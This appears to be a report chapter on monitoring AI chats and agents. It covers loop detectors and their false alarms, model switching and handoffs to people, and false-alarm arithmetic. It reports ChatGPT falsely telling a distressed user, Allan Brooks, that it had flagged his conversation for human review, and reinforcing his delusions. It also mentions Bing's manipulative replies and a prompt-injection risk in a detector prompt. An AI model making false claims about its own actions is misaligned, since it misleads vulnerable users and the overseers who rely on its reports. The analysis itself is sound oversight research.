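A turn limit works like a monitor whose score is the number of turns so far, and its false-alarm rate is the share of healthy conversations that run past the limit. Suppose 3% of the cooking assistant's healthy chats last longer than 40 turns. A 40-turn limit interrupts all of those and lets a loop that starts at turn six continue for another 34 turns. Raising the limit interrupts fewer healthy chats but lets loops run longer.

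The best-known chatbot turn limit came from Microsoft, which launched a chat feature in its search engine Bing in February 2023. Within days the company wrote that sessions of 15 or more questions could make Bing repetitive or provoke replies outside its intended tone. In one widely reported conversation, the chatbot told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, counting a question and its answer as one turn. After the fifth turn the user had to start a new topic, and the software cleared the context.

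Microsoft said the vast majority of people found their answer within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Fifty messages are about 25 turns, so the 1% figure does not show how many conversations a five-turn limit cut short. The company raised the limit to six turns a few days later and kept raising it over the following months.

### Gemini CLI

Gemini CLI is a Google program in which a model works on a user's code from the command line. Users can set a maximum number of turns per session, but according to the official list of settings, the default is unlimited. Loop detection is on by default, so ending a runaway session depends mostly on the detector.

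The detector has three layers, which Google (2025) describes in comments in the program's code:

1. The first counts repeated tool calls.
2. The second hashes fixed-size chunks of the model's text as it arrives. It raises an alarm when the same chunk recurs often enough and the copies are, on average, no more than five chunk lengths apart. With 50-character chunks, that would be 250 characters. This layer pauses inside blocks of code, where repetition is normal.
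3. The third asks a language model, every so often, whether the recent turns look like a loop.

A turn here is one round of the model's work, and a single request from the user can lead to dozens of them.

Loop detection sometimes interrupted useful work. In January 2026 the developer SandyTao520 (2026) proposed a setting that turns it off, for users whose productive repetition kept triggering it. The program now has this setting, but using it also removes the protection against real loops.

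A month later, the same developer reported in *fix(core): reduce LLM-based loop detection false positives* (SandyTao520, 2026) that the third layer had been flagging legitimate batch jobs, such as adding a header to many files. The checking model received the recent turns but not the original request, which would have shown that the user wanted a long series of similar edits. Its instructions also used vague phrases such as "a decent number of times", made an exception only for repeated edits to the same file, and never told it to compare the arguments of the tool calls. The model could therefore mistake edits to fifty different files for one edit repeated fifty times.

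The project adopted a fix on 2 March. The checking model now receives the user's request, along with instructions to compare file paths, line numbers and content. The instructions also list work that does not count as a loop, including edits across many files and repeated builds during debugging.

The fix also made the checks less frequent. The first check moved from turn 30 to turn 40, and the default interval between checks rose from three turns to ten. At the default interval, a 100-turn task would have had 24 checks before the change and seven after it. If each check has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm drops from 38% to 13%, even without a better checking model. But a loop the first two layers can't recognise may run for ten more turns before the first check.

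Reviewers were asked to run 51 automated tests on the change, which confirm that the program follows its new rules. The tests do not measure how often the checking model is right about real sessions, so it is unclear how much the better instructions contributed.

Giving the checking model the user's request created a new weakness, because the request could contain text written to manipulate the model. Google's automated code reviewer flagged this, and the developers then put the request inside labelled tags. The tags should help the model treat the request as information rather than instructions, but they do not guarantee it.

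Another false alarm involved no repetition. LyalinDotCom's *Long-running shell commands incorrectly trigger loop detection* describes a slow text search through a large codebase. The user saw no sign that the search was still running, then got a warning about a potential loop and a choice to keep loop detection or disable it. The search ended with an error code. LyalinDotCom asked for a simple indicator that the command was running. Offering to disable loop detection is also a poor choice, because a user who accepts after a false alarm has no protection if the model does loop later in the session.

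Another change, aishaneeshah's *feat(loop-reduction): implement iterative loop detection and model feedback*, replaced the immediate stop with two steps, so a first alarm no longer ends the run. At the first detection, the software cuts off the current reply and sends the model a message that identifies the kind of repetition. The message also instructs the model to confirm that it is making progress and, if it is not, to rethink its approach. The user sees no loop warning after this first detection. A second detection ends the run, even if it comes from a different layer.

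After a successful recovery, the count stays at one, and the detector resets only when the user sends a new prompt. Two false alarms can therefore stop a long task, even if the agent did a lot of good work between them.

Many of the people these changes were meant for can no longer use Gemini CLI in the same way. According to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*, it stopped serving individual and consumer subscription accounts on 18 June 2026, and Google directs those users to its Antigravity products. Companies with a Standard or Enterprise subscription are not affected.

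### Cursor and the evidence from complaints

Users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, have reported similar problems. The forum thread *False positive in Agent Looping detection* describes a user who asked Cursor for an explanation of internet addresses, with 2001:db8::1 written out as 128 binary digits, including 98 zeros in a row. Cursor stopped the reply partway through the zeros and showed a message saying that the model was stuck in a repeating pattern and that the user should try a different model or a new conversation.

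The user tried two other models, and both triggered the same error. A Cursor employee agreed it looked like a false alarm and suggested asking for the digits in a code block or in groups of eight. The code block worked, which suggests Cursor's detector, like Gemini CLI's, treats code differently from ordinary text. The error message had attributed the fault to the model, so its advice could not have helped.

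Other reports involve agents that operate a web browser. In *How to disable loop detection?*, an agent playing a puzzle game took a screenshot after each key press to see what had changed. Staff called this valid behaviour and said that users could not turn the detection off. In *Connectivity issues abruptly break running streams of changes*, staff wrote that the detector could also go off wrongly during long tasks with many changes.

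Users can disagree about whether an interruption was a mistake. In *Too aggressive loop detection*, the user Danack describes an agent testing a website button that was off the edge of the page. The agent kept looking for ways to click it. Cursor halted the run and offered to resume it, then halted it again without that option. Danack thinks the agent was acting sensibly and Cursor should have left it alone. Another user in the thread regards such interruptions as a safety brake, since an agent that keeps failing to click an off-screen button can waste a lot of tokens. That user takes a halt as a cue to give the agent more precise instructions.

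A third user was developing a server that provides tools to agents, and needed the agent to test several of them in a row. The user said Cursor halted the test every time, even though the agent was calling different tools. Staff called the detector's behaviour a known issue and said the team was working on distinguishing real loops from normal retries.

The detector had real faults, which Cursor's own staff acknowledged, but these threads can't show whether it did more harm than good. People complain when software interrupts their work, but they rarely post about a loop that was stopped early. Suppose a detector stops 1,000 real loops and 20 healthy runs. Its precision is 98%, yet the forum may contain only complaints about the 20. Where there is no breaker, the bias is reversed, and people complain about bills, like the one for £400.

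A company could get better evidence by running its detector silently on a sample of sessions. Each session would continue after an alarm, and people would then judge whether the agent had really been stuck.

### Graded responses

Several other agents also try a milder measure before stopping. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, has changed its approach within a few months. In May 2026, OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* described detectors that searched the last 30 tool calls for repeated calls, alternation between two calls, and repeated status checks that found no change. The software warned at ten repetitions, blocked the pattern at 20 and tripped a general circuit breaker at 30. These features were all off by default. The documentation recommended them for smaller models and said flagship models "rarely need" them.

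By late November a simpler rule had replaced those settings. According to the newer edition of OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection*, the software compares each call only with the one before it. The third identical call in a row still runs, but the model receives a note telling it to change its approach. The software blocks the twentieth in a row and ends the turn. This rule is on by default for every model, so the earlier advice about flagship models no longer applies. Neither edition gives measurements of how often any model loops.

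OpenRouter's *Doom-Loop Detection* describes an optional feature for developers who build agents on OpenRouter, a service that provides access to models from many companies. The feature counts a call as a repeat only if the model has received the result of the earlier call, so five identical calls sent at once count as one. Developers can choose responses for different thresholds, including a silent record, a message to the model, one turn on a stronger model, a refusal and a stop. The silent record would suit a trial that could settle the arguments about Cursor.

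Two coding agents check for shorter sequences of repeated tool calls. Earlier documentation for OpenCode lists a check that asks the user for permission when the agent makes the same call three times with identical input. In *fix: detect and stop tool call infinite loops*, huaiyuWangh added a rule to the agent Crush that stops a run when the same call with the same result appears more than five times within ten steps.

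| Program | What it counts | Response before a stop | Stop | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Repeated calls or text, or a model's verdict | Message to the model at the first detection | Second detection | On |
| OpenClaw, May 2026 | Repeated or alternating calls | Warning at 10, refusal at 20 | 30 | Off |
| OpenClaw, November 2026 | Identical calls in a row | Note to the model at 3 | 20 | On |
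| OpenRouter | Identical calls, server requests or text | Record at 2, refusal at 3 | 6 | Off |
| OpenCode, earlier version | Identical calls | Question to the user at 3 | The user decides | On |
| Crush | Identical calls with identical results in ten steps | None | 6 | On |

Warning the model before stopping it lets a developer act early with little risk. OpenClaw's note adds a sentence to the context and the call still runs, so a false alarm at the third call does very little harm. The stop leaves the user with an unfinished task, but it comes only after 17 more identical calls.

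Refusing a call does not always require stopping the conversation, but continuing is risky. OpenRouter warns that a model can keep requesting a refused call indefinitely. Chen and colleagues also saw repeated requests for calls that their blocker had refused.

For some loops, how a rule counts calls matters more than its threshold. If an agent alternates between reading a file and running the tests, OpenClaw's current rule never triggers, because each call differs from the one before, though the retired version had a detector for this pattern. Crush's rule also misses it if the agent makes one call per step, since ten steps contain five copies of each call and the rule requires more than five. OpenRouter catches it because other calls in between do not reset its count.

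Like OpenDev's rule, that same feature can interrupt a normal routine of editing and testing, because OpenRouter's default settings would soon block the repeated test call. OpenClaw's current rule instead resets the count after each edit. OpenRouter lets developers exempt a tool or define what counts as the same call, which helps those who anticipate the problem. They can also make the detector ignore a field such as a timestamp, which would otherwise make every repeated call look new. OpenClaw also exempts tools that are supposed to repeat, such as one that waits for another program to finish.

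The programs also differ in what happens after a stop. OpenClaw prompts the user to send a new message, which resets the count, so an agent that resumes its loop immediately can make another 19 identical calls before the software blocks one. With OpenRouter, a new message lets the run continue but doesn't reset the count, so a renewed loop quickly triggers the detector again. Both leave the repeated calls in the context unless the developer or the user removes them. In the Cursor thread, one user recommended typing "continue" instead of pressing the resume button, on the theory that this resets the counter. If so, it would restart an agent stuck in a loop as easily as one that was working properly.

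OpenCode's repeated-call check asks the user a question, so it works only if someone is there to answer. A developer who wants an agent to run overnight can set the permission to "allow" in advance, but the check then stops nothing. An unattended run needs a limit that does not depend on a reply. OpenCode's current documentation, *Permissions*, states that the check is not among the core permission actions of version 2.

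### Agents with no known loop breaker

The coding agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, may have no loop detector. The developer of another agent claimed in a code comment (koda_core's *loop_guard.rs*) that both have "zero" loop detection and just trust the model. The developer preferred Gemini CLI's approach, which sends the model a message the first time it detects a loop and stops the second time.

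That is an outside developer's claim, and official documentation does little to settle it. OpenAI explains that Codex keeps running tools and returning the results to the model until the model stops requesting tools and writes a message to the user. GitHub's *agent loop* similarly describes Copilot CLI as calling the model repeatedly until the task is done. In both accounts, the model normally ends the loop itself. This is compatible with having no detector or with having one that steps in only when the model doesn't end the loop.

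Letting the model decide when to stop is reasonable if it rarely loops, and even the older Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never looped on standard test problems. But a rare loop can be expensive if nobody is watching, so a developer who trusts the model still has good reason to set a spending limit.

### Chats that the model ends

In August 2025 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 could end chats in its consumer apps in rare, extreme cases of persistently harmful or abusive behaviour, such as repeated requests for sexual content involving children. It presented this mainly as part of its research on the possible welfare of AI models. The company said it was highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, but that Opus 4 had shown a pattern of apparent distress in pre-release tests when users persisted with harmful requests.

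Under the rules at launch, Claude may end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to. Anthropic instructed it not to end a chat when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The user can't send any more messages in the ended chat but can start a new one at once, or roll the old one back by editing an earlier message and continuing from there.

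The rule for ending chats depends on the user's conduct, not on whether the conversation has broken down. A chat in which a user makes twenty abusive requests may qualify, even if Claude correctly refuses every one. The father with his three lentil curries has done nothing abusive, so Claude has no reason under the rule to end his chat, however badly it is going. The two problems can overlap if a user becomes abusive because the assistant keeps repeating itself. Ending the chat then would penalise the user for the assistant's fault, and a context reset or a different model would be better.

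This design also relies on the model having the conversation to decide when to end it, with no separate monitor. That may work for abuse, which a model can recognise in the user's messages. It is less promising for loops and lost tasks, where the model would have to judge the conversation from the same history that is misleading it. The paired copies of Claude Opus 4 that could end their conversation usually did so before its spiritual phase, so that test does not show that a model already in a bad state would end the conversation.

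## Handing the conversation to another model or a person

A user whose chat has stopped may still need a refund, a correct answer or help in a crisis. A *handoff* transfers the conversation, or responsibility for it, to another model or to a person. Handoffs differ in how much they transfer:

| What moves | Who answers next | Example | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next reply | Another model, for one message | A chatbot switches models when a message is emotional | The tone changes and the user doesn't know why |
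| The whole conversation | Another model or a person, until the end | A shop's chatbot transfers a customer to an employee | The customer has to explain everything again |
| Responsibility for the user | The original model | A company alerts a user's friend to a possible suicide risk | Nobody acts on the alert |

In Ghassel and colleagues' system, a larger model rewrites a draft reply that seems likely to cause a breakdown, but it does not take over the rest of the conversation.

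A working handoff needs:

- a trigger, such as an alarm or a request from the user
- a receiver with the time and authority to solve the problem
- the part of the history that the receiver needs
- a truthful notice that tells the user who is answering and what will happen next

Suppose the father asks to talk to a supermarket employee after the cooking assistant suggests peanut noodles. If the employee receives only the note "wants a new dish for Thursday", the next suggestion might be chicken satay. The full transcript includes the peanut allergy, but an employee with ten chats open may not read forty messages to find it. A new model would read them all, but it might copy the old model's mistakes, as models copied failed attempts in the tests by Cheng and colleagues.

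A short note can avoid both problems if it lists the user's requirements in their own words, the suggestions they have rejected, and what is still undecided. It also has to include any signs of danger in the history, as OpenAI's safety summaries do between conversations. But if a customer needs a refund and the employee can't approve one, the employee can only apologise or transfer the customer again, however good the note is.

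### ChatGPT's switch to another model

In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a system that could switch models in the middle of a ChatGPT conversation. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that when a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, the system could switch to a reasoning model or to a GPT-5 model designed for such cases. It decided separately for each message, and each switch was temporary.

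Turley was responding to users who had noticed the switches. According to The Decoder, ChatGPT did not notify people when it changed models. One user documented a switch, others got similar results, and together they identified a model named "gpt-5-chat-safety". A technical review by the user Lex found that harmless emotional or personal messages often went to this model, as did questions about ChatGPT's persona or awareness. A second model seemed to receive messages that might be asking for something illegal. These tests show what could trigger a switch, but not how many ordinary messages were affected.

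The trigger was also broader than OpenAI had first suggested in a blog post, which described the routing as a safeguard for moments of acute distress. Turley's statement covered any sensitive or emotional topic.

Many of the complaints came from paying subscribers. Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that they could not turn the switching off and often could not tell when it had happened. One subscriber argued that adults should be free to choose the model that suits their work and the risk they accept, and called the model menu "basically UI theater". Other critics found the system patronising and thought it blurred the line between protecting children and restricting everyone.

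Turley answered that the goal was to give replies in line with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. He added that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. This is weak notice because a user has to suspect a switch before asking. The question is also a new message, so the system might send it to a different model from the one that wrote the reply that prompted it.

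Switching models one message at a time works better for a single disclosure than for a conversation that has been going wrong for hours. If a user mentions a death in the family and then asks for a recipe, the default model can safely provide the recipe. But a user who has spent a hundred messages building a delusion might next ask a question about patents. Because that message isn't emotional, the default model could answer it with the whole delusion still in its context.

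### What remains of the switching

On 11 December 2025 OpenAI removed the automatic switching for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. These users now got GPT-5.2 Instant, a fast and cheap model, unless they chose another manually. The release note, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, described the removal as a change to switching "for reasoning". But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, it also ended the forwarding of messages that showed signs of psychological distress.

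The main reasons for the change had little to do with safety. OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat. WIRED's source said the router had reduced the number of daily users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. The router also made ChatGPT more expensive to run. Soon after the router's launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the share of free users who used reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7%.

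OpenAI justified the loss of the safety feature by pointing out that GPT-5.2 Instant now scored better on safety benchmarks. The argument is reasonable in principle, because a handoff helps only if the other model does better, and a good default model also protects people whose distress the router would have missed. But it depends on how GPT-5.2 Instant compares with the model that would otherwise have received the distressed messages, preferably in long conversations, rather than with the previous default model.

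The router stayed on for Plus and Pro subscribers in December 2025, and OpenAI said it might return for free users once the technology improved. Part of the dispute has since become moot. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026), OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4o and the original GPT-5 models from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Many of the complaining subscribers had wanted to keep those models.

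It is unclear whether ChatGPT still sends paying users' messages to another model when the users are distressed. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (May 2026) lists safeguards for sensitive conversations, including helplines, suggestions to take a break and training developed with more than 170 mental health experts, but does not mention switching to another model. OpenAI seems to have put more effort into making the default model good enough, which would make this kind of handoff less necessary.

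### Silent and open transfers

The best reason to switch models silently is that an interruption can do harm just when the user most needs a good reply. Someone who has written about suicide for the first time might see a message about a transfer to a safety model as a rejection and stop writing. A false alarm also does little harm when the switch is silent. If the system mistakes a sad short story for a confession, its writer gets one overly careful answer and carries on. Because both models belong to the same company, the switch does not give any new person access to the conversation.

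One reason to tell users about a switch to another model is consent, since some of them chose a particular model and paid for it. A user who knows about a switch can also correct a mistaken one, for example by explaining that a despairing passage comes from a novel. The notice also explains an abrupt change of tone, which a distressed person might otherwise take personally. If people discover hidden switches, they may doubt every reply, including those from the model they chose.

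What happened with ChatGPT supports the point about trust, because users discovered the switches anyway and OpenAI had to explain them afterwards. But we can learn little from it about how distressed users fared, because someone who got a better reply from the second model had no reason to post about it and may never have known about the switch. OpenAI could measure this by showing a notice to a random half of the users it switches, then comparing how many continue the conversation and how safe the replies are.

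When another model takes over, a small label beside the reply, with a clickable explanation, would let users object while keeping most of the benefits of switching silently. A handoff to a person needs a clearer notice, because a stranger will read what the user wrote to a machine.

### The Allan Brooks case

Allan Brooks, the ChatGPT user who came to believe he had made a mathematical breakthrough, tried to get the conversation handed over himself. Steven Adler, a safety researcher at OpenAI until January 2025, analysed the complete transcripts with Brooks's permission. They run to more than a million words over nearly a month. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how ChatGPT convinced Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands and that signals from his future self proved he could not die.

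When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know immediately. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally" for review. When Brooks asked whether this was true, ChatGPT assured him that his distress had automatically triggered a critical flag and that it had also raised one manually. A few hours later he asked about the status of his report, and ChatGPT claimed the conversation was now marked for human review as a serious incident.

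ChatGPT had made all of this up. OpenAI confirmed to Adler by email that ChatGPT could not start a human review or see whether any automatic system had flagged the conversation.

A false notice can be worse than none, because a user who believes that help is coming may stop looking for it. Brooks was sceptical enough to contact OpenAI's support team directly, but other users may not be. Adler mentions another distressed user, who died in April 2025 and had believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

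The support team did receive Brooks's reports, but it did not handle them much better. He wrote that the experience had affected him severely and offered to share the transcripts. After an exchange with an automated screening message, he got instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and the memories it had stored about him. He answered that he was reporting psychological harm and asked for his report to go to the company's safety or legal team. The next reply said that ChatGPT can make mistakes and encouraged him to give bad answers a thumbs-down. He wrote a third time with more detail and files of excerpts, and again OpenAI did not address what he had reported.

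Brooks had supplied the trigger and much of the history himself, but he had no one with the authority to act on his report, or at least to pass it to someone who could. Adler sympathizes with OpenAI's difficulty, since the company receives an enormous number of questions and many of its support staff are not equipped to deal with people in crisis.

Adler also reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in these transcripts. The analysis was published about five months after the conversation, so it doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI received an alarm at the time. It does suggest that the problem could have been detected during the conversation, but an alarm would still have needed to lead to a safer reply or to a person who could step in.

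To prevent false promises of escalation, Adler recommends giving the chatbot a current list of its features and regularly testing whether it describes them honestly. Developers could also have the software check any draft reply that claims to have reported or transferred the conversation, and block the claim if there is no record of that action. This would be more reliable than asking a judge whether the claim sounds true, since the judges in Advani's tests often accepted false reports of success. The software would still have to recognise the many ways a model can phrase such a claim. A simpler design is to have the software, rather than the model, announce the transfer by sending a fixed message with a reference number once it has gone through.

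### Trusted Contact

OpenAI has since built a way to involve a person when a user may be suicidal. It announced the plan in February 2026 in OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), which also reported that a California court had combined several mental health lawsuits involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding. The feature, *Trusted Contact*, followed in May. It extends to adults an alert that parents could already receive about a teenager's linked account, and it works as follows:

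1. An adult user names one other adult, such as a friend or relative, in ChatGPT's settings. That person has a week to accept.
2. Automated systems monitor the user's conversations for talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern.
3. If they find any, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact first and suggests ways to start the conversation.
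4. A small team of specially trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious, the contact gets a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or in the app.

The message says only that suicide came up in a potentially concerning way and asks the contact to check in. It contains no quotations or transcripts. ChatGPT keeps answering the user, and none of these steps brings the reviewers into the chat.

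Several parts of the design protect the user. Both people have to agree beforehand, and either can withdraw at any time. Human review can stop a false alarm before it frightens the contact. Unlike the silent switching in September 2025, the feature also depends on notifying the user. OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* says that if users do not receive the notice, the company will not send the conversation to human reviewers under this feature or alert the contact.

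After seeing the notice, a user who does not want the contact to know might stop confiding in ChatGPT or remove the contact. OpenAI could have avoided this by alerting the contact secretly, but people would then have good reason not to sign up.

The feature does nothing for people who have not set it up, which is its biggest gap. Someone with no close friends cannot use it, and someone already in crisis may not think of it. It works only with personal accounts, so it does not cover a student who uses ChatGPT through a university's shared workspace. It would not have helped Brooks with his delusions, since the trigger is talk of suicide. The May announcement used the broader term self-harm, but the help page refers only to suicide, so the feature may not cover a user who talks about cutting without wanting to die.

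Speed is another limitation. The one-hour target covers only the review, so if a user writes at 2 a.m. and the reviewers take 50 minutes, the message arrives while the contact is probably asleep. The contact also can't tell from the message whether the user described a plan for tonight or a passing thought. Sharing the transcript would show which it was, but would expose things the user never meant a friend to read. OpenAI might reduce this problem by letting users choose in advance whether the contact should learn how urgent the situation seems.

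It is also unclear who is responsible for the user after the alert. OpenAI warns that the feature is neither an emergency service nor a crisis response system. In its sample message, OpenAI tells contacts that they are not responsible for keeping the user safe, and elsewhere it describes them as one part of a broader support network. This is fair to a friend who has no training, but the handoff therefore adds a person who may help without giving anyone the duty to do so. In these announcements, OpenAI gives a target for the review but does not report how often it meets that target, how many alerts are mistaken or how many emergencies the system misses.

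### Lost context in customer service

In customer service, a handoff usually moves the whole conversation from a chatbot to an employee. Customers often complain that they have to start again. The available figures come from Twilio, which sells communication software and so has an interest in the subject. It surveyed 7,652 consumers and 660 business leaders in 18 countries and regions in spring 2026.

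TechTarget Japan's *「また同じ説明か」 消費者の半数が離脱するAIチャットbotの“記憶喪失* (2026) reports the results for Japan. Of 34 business leaders, 83% said their chatbot recognised returning customers and could refer to past exchanges. Of 351 consumers, 54% said they had had to repeat information they had already given in a conversation with a chatbot.

The two percentages contradict each other less directly than they seem to. The consumers may not have been customers of the 34 leaders' companies, and a chatbot can have access to old exchanges without passing them to an employee. With only 34 leaders in the sample, each one also accounts for about three percentage points. The survey suggests that having to repeat oneself is common, but it can't show how often this happens at a transfer or how much a better handoff note would help.

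A company could check its own records to see whether, after each transfer, the employee asks for something the customer has already told the chatbot. These repeated questions would also show which details are often missing from the handover note.

### Access to a person

Customers need a way to ask for a handoff, but businesses have a financial reason to make asking difficult. A common measure of a chatbot's success is *containment*, the share of conversations that never reach an employee. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that a customer who gives up and closes the chat counts as a success by this measure. Suppose 70 of 100 chats end without reaching an employee, and 25 of those customers return within three days with the same problem. Containment is 70%, but the chatbot solved at most 45 of the problems on the first attempt.

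Surveys suggest that most people prefer talking to a person. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) cites a company's 2024 survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. Only about 13% of all respondents would wait 11 minutes or more. The survey measured what people expected to prefer, so it does not show whether a person would have solved their problem faster. The committee was not neutral, since its summary states that "everybody hates" these chatbots.

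Chatbots are useful for simple questions, such as when a shop opens. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) notes that they handle large numbers of routine enquiries cheaply and at any hour, which shortens the average wait. The people harmed are those with an unusual or urgent problem, such as a disputed debt, who get stuck in what the committee calls "chatbot purgatory".

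In 2026, California passed a law on handing over conversations, and New York City has proposed a rule. GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces the text of the California law, which will probably take effect on 1 January 2027. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, and Brinsa describe the New York proposal.

| | California | New York City |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed on 28 September 2026 | Proposed on 20 October 2026, with a hearing set for 19 November |
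| Businesses covered | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Any that do business in the city |
| Route to a person | A simple feature, such as a common command or menu option | A single step, such as pressing 0 |
| Waiting time | A good-faith effort to connect within 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | An estimated wait, or an alternative such as a callback if the queue is unreasonably long |
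| Penalty | Up to $5,000, then up to $10,000 for each later violation | $525, then $1,050, then $3,500 for each later violation |

Under New York City's proposed rule, the city would presume that a business is in violation if it provides no way to reach a person. The business could try to prove otherwise, so offering a person would not be strictly required. The proposal covers old telephone menus as well as chatbots because it defines an automated system as one in which technology does all or nearly all of the communicating.

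The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies opposed time limits. CalChamber (2026) argued that the limits would rush employees, which could cause mistakes, stress and data security breaches. The concern is plausible, because an employee who hurries through an identity check could give the wrong person access to an account. The final law addresses much of this concern by letting businesses offer an appointment instead of an immediate connection, and meet the good-faith standard by using commercially reasonable methods designed to comply. This flexibility also weakens the 15-minute guarantee.

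In California, a business must connect a customer only when the customer asks. This helps someone who is annoyed at receiving the lentil curry three times, but not someone who doesn't know that anything is wrong, like the AT&T callers whose system completed the wrong task without any sign of trouble. New York's proposal goes further by making it a violation for a business to repeatedly and unreasonably send customers to menus that don't address their problem, or give them irrelevant or incorrect answers. A business with a chatbot would therefore have good reason to monitor it for loops and lost tasks, although the proposal doesn't specify a method.

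California's law also doesn't require the business to give the employee the conversation's history or the power to fix the problem. A company could connect every customer within 15 minutes to someone who asks them to explain the problem again and can't issue a refund. The law also excludes services that have a free option, so it probably wouldn't cover support for a product such as ChatGPT.

New York would require businesses to count how many interactions their systems resolved without a transfer and how many involved customers who had already used the system in the previous 72 hours, according to Chatbots Behaving Badly, Brinsa's website. Many repeat contacts would suggest that the problems reported as resolved were not. The required logs would also show whether customers reached a person, only joined a queue, or received an alternative. They would not record whether the employee then corrected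 a charge or made a promised call, so the city would still need complaints or follow-up surveys to find out which handoffs had worked.

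## How many false alarms are acceptable

The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on how common the fault is, how often the monitor checks for it, and how much harm a false alarm does. A rate that suits a loop detector in a coding agent would be far too high for a system that contacts the police.

### Rare faults

In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimates that 0.07% of the users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of these cases and raises a false alarm on 1% of everything else:

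| | Per million users | Per million messages |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 700 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 630 | 90 |
| False alarms | 9,993 | 9,999 |
| Precision | 5.9% | 0.9% |

This monitor would be far more accurate than TRACER, but it would still raise 16 false alarms for every correct one when it judges users, and 111 when it judges single messages. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote: "To get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives." It compares the task to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

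OpenAI's figures measure distress among users, not degenerate conversations. They are also rough, and the company warns that small differences in measurement can change them a lot. If the true share of users were twice as high, the precision would be about 11%.

Other faults are much more common. Chen and colleagues found that the small model Qwen3-8B looped in 29% of its runs on one set of tasks, and at that rate the same monitor would have a precision of 97%. Rarity is therefore a serious problem for a monitor of dangerous delusions in a general chatbot, but not for a loop detector on a weak agent. A developer has to measure how often the fault occurs in their product to judge whether a false-alarm rate is acceptable.

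### Repeated checks

Most monitors check a conversation many times. If the false-alarm rate is 0.1% per turn and turns are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over 200 turns is:

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

If a detector raises a false alarm about once in 1,000 turns, the chance of at least one false alarm over 20 turns is only 2%. To keep that chance at 5% over 200 turns, the developer would need a rate of about one false alarm in 3,900 turns.

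Turns in a real conversation are not independent. Someone writing a horror novel may set off the same alarm on every turn, while someone planning dinners never does. Suppose the average is still 0.1% per turn across healthy 200-turn conversations. The share of conversations with a false alarm could be as low as 0.1%, if each affected conversation triggers the alarm on every turn, or as high as 20%, if none triggers it more than once. The 18% is close to the worst case for the number of people affected. But when false alarms cluster, the same few people get all of them, which the average rate does not show.

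### When an alarm is worth acting on

Let p be the probability that the fault is real. If it is, the response works with probability e and avoids a loss L. If the conversation is healthy, the response does harm c. Acting does more good than harm on average when:

p · e · L > (1 − p) · c

Solving for p gives the cutoff:

p > c / (c + e · L)

Dubey recovered 45% of failed runs by rolling them back and supplying the name of the failed check. Suppose e is therefore 0.45, and L is 100 in arbitrary units. If disturbing a healthy conversation does 1 unit of harm, the cutoff is 1/46, or about 2%. If it does 20 units, the cutoff is 20/65, or about 31%.

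The rule comes from medicine, where doctors have to decide whether to treat someone who may not be ill. *Decision curve analysis revisited* gives it in nearly the same form: doctors should treat a patient when the expected benefit if the patient is ill exceeds the expected harm if the patient is healthy.

The table applies the rule to several responses. Apart from the two values of 0.45, the numbers are invented.

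| Response | Harm of a false alarm (c) | Chance that it works (e) | Loss avoided (L) | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 1 | 0.45 | 100 | 2% |
| Context reset | 20 | 0.45 | 100 | 31% |
| Stopping an agent's run | 60 | 0.95 | 100 | 39% |
| Message to a friend about a suicide risk | 200 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 17% |
| Call to the police about a suicide risk | 2,000 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 67% |

A needless reminder only adds a sentence to the context, while a needless reset deletes what the user has explained. Stopping a runaway agent nearly always prevents further waste, but stopping a healthy one can throw away hours of work. Although a mistaken message to a friend does more harm than any of these, the cutoff for sending one is lower than the cutoff for a reset because a life may be at stake. In the lentil curry loop, the cutoff for messaging a friend would be close to 100%, because the friend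 would have almost no chance of fixing it.

These results depend heavily on e, which is hard to measure outside a test with exact answers. If the message to the friend helped in 1 case out of 100 instead of 1 in 10, its cutoff would rise from 17% to 67%.

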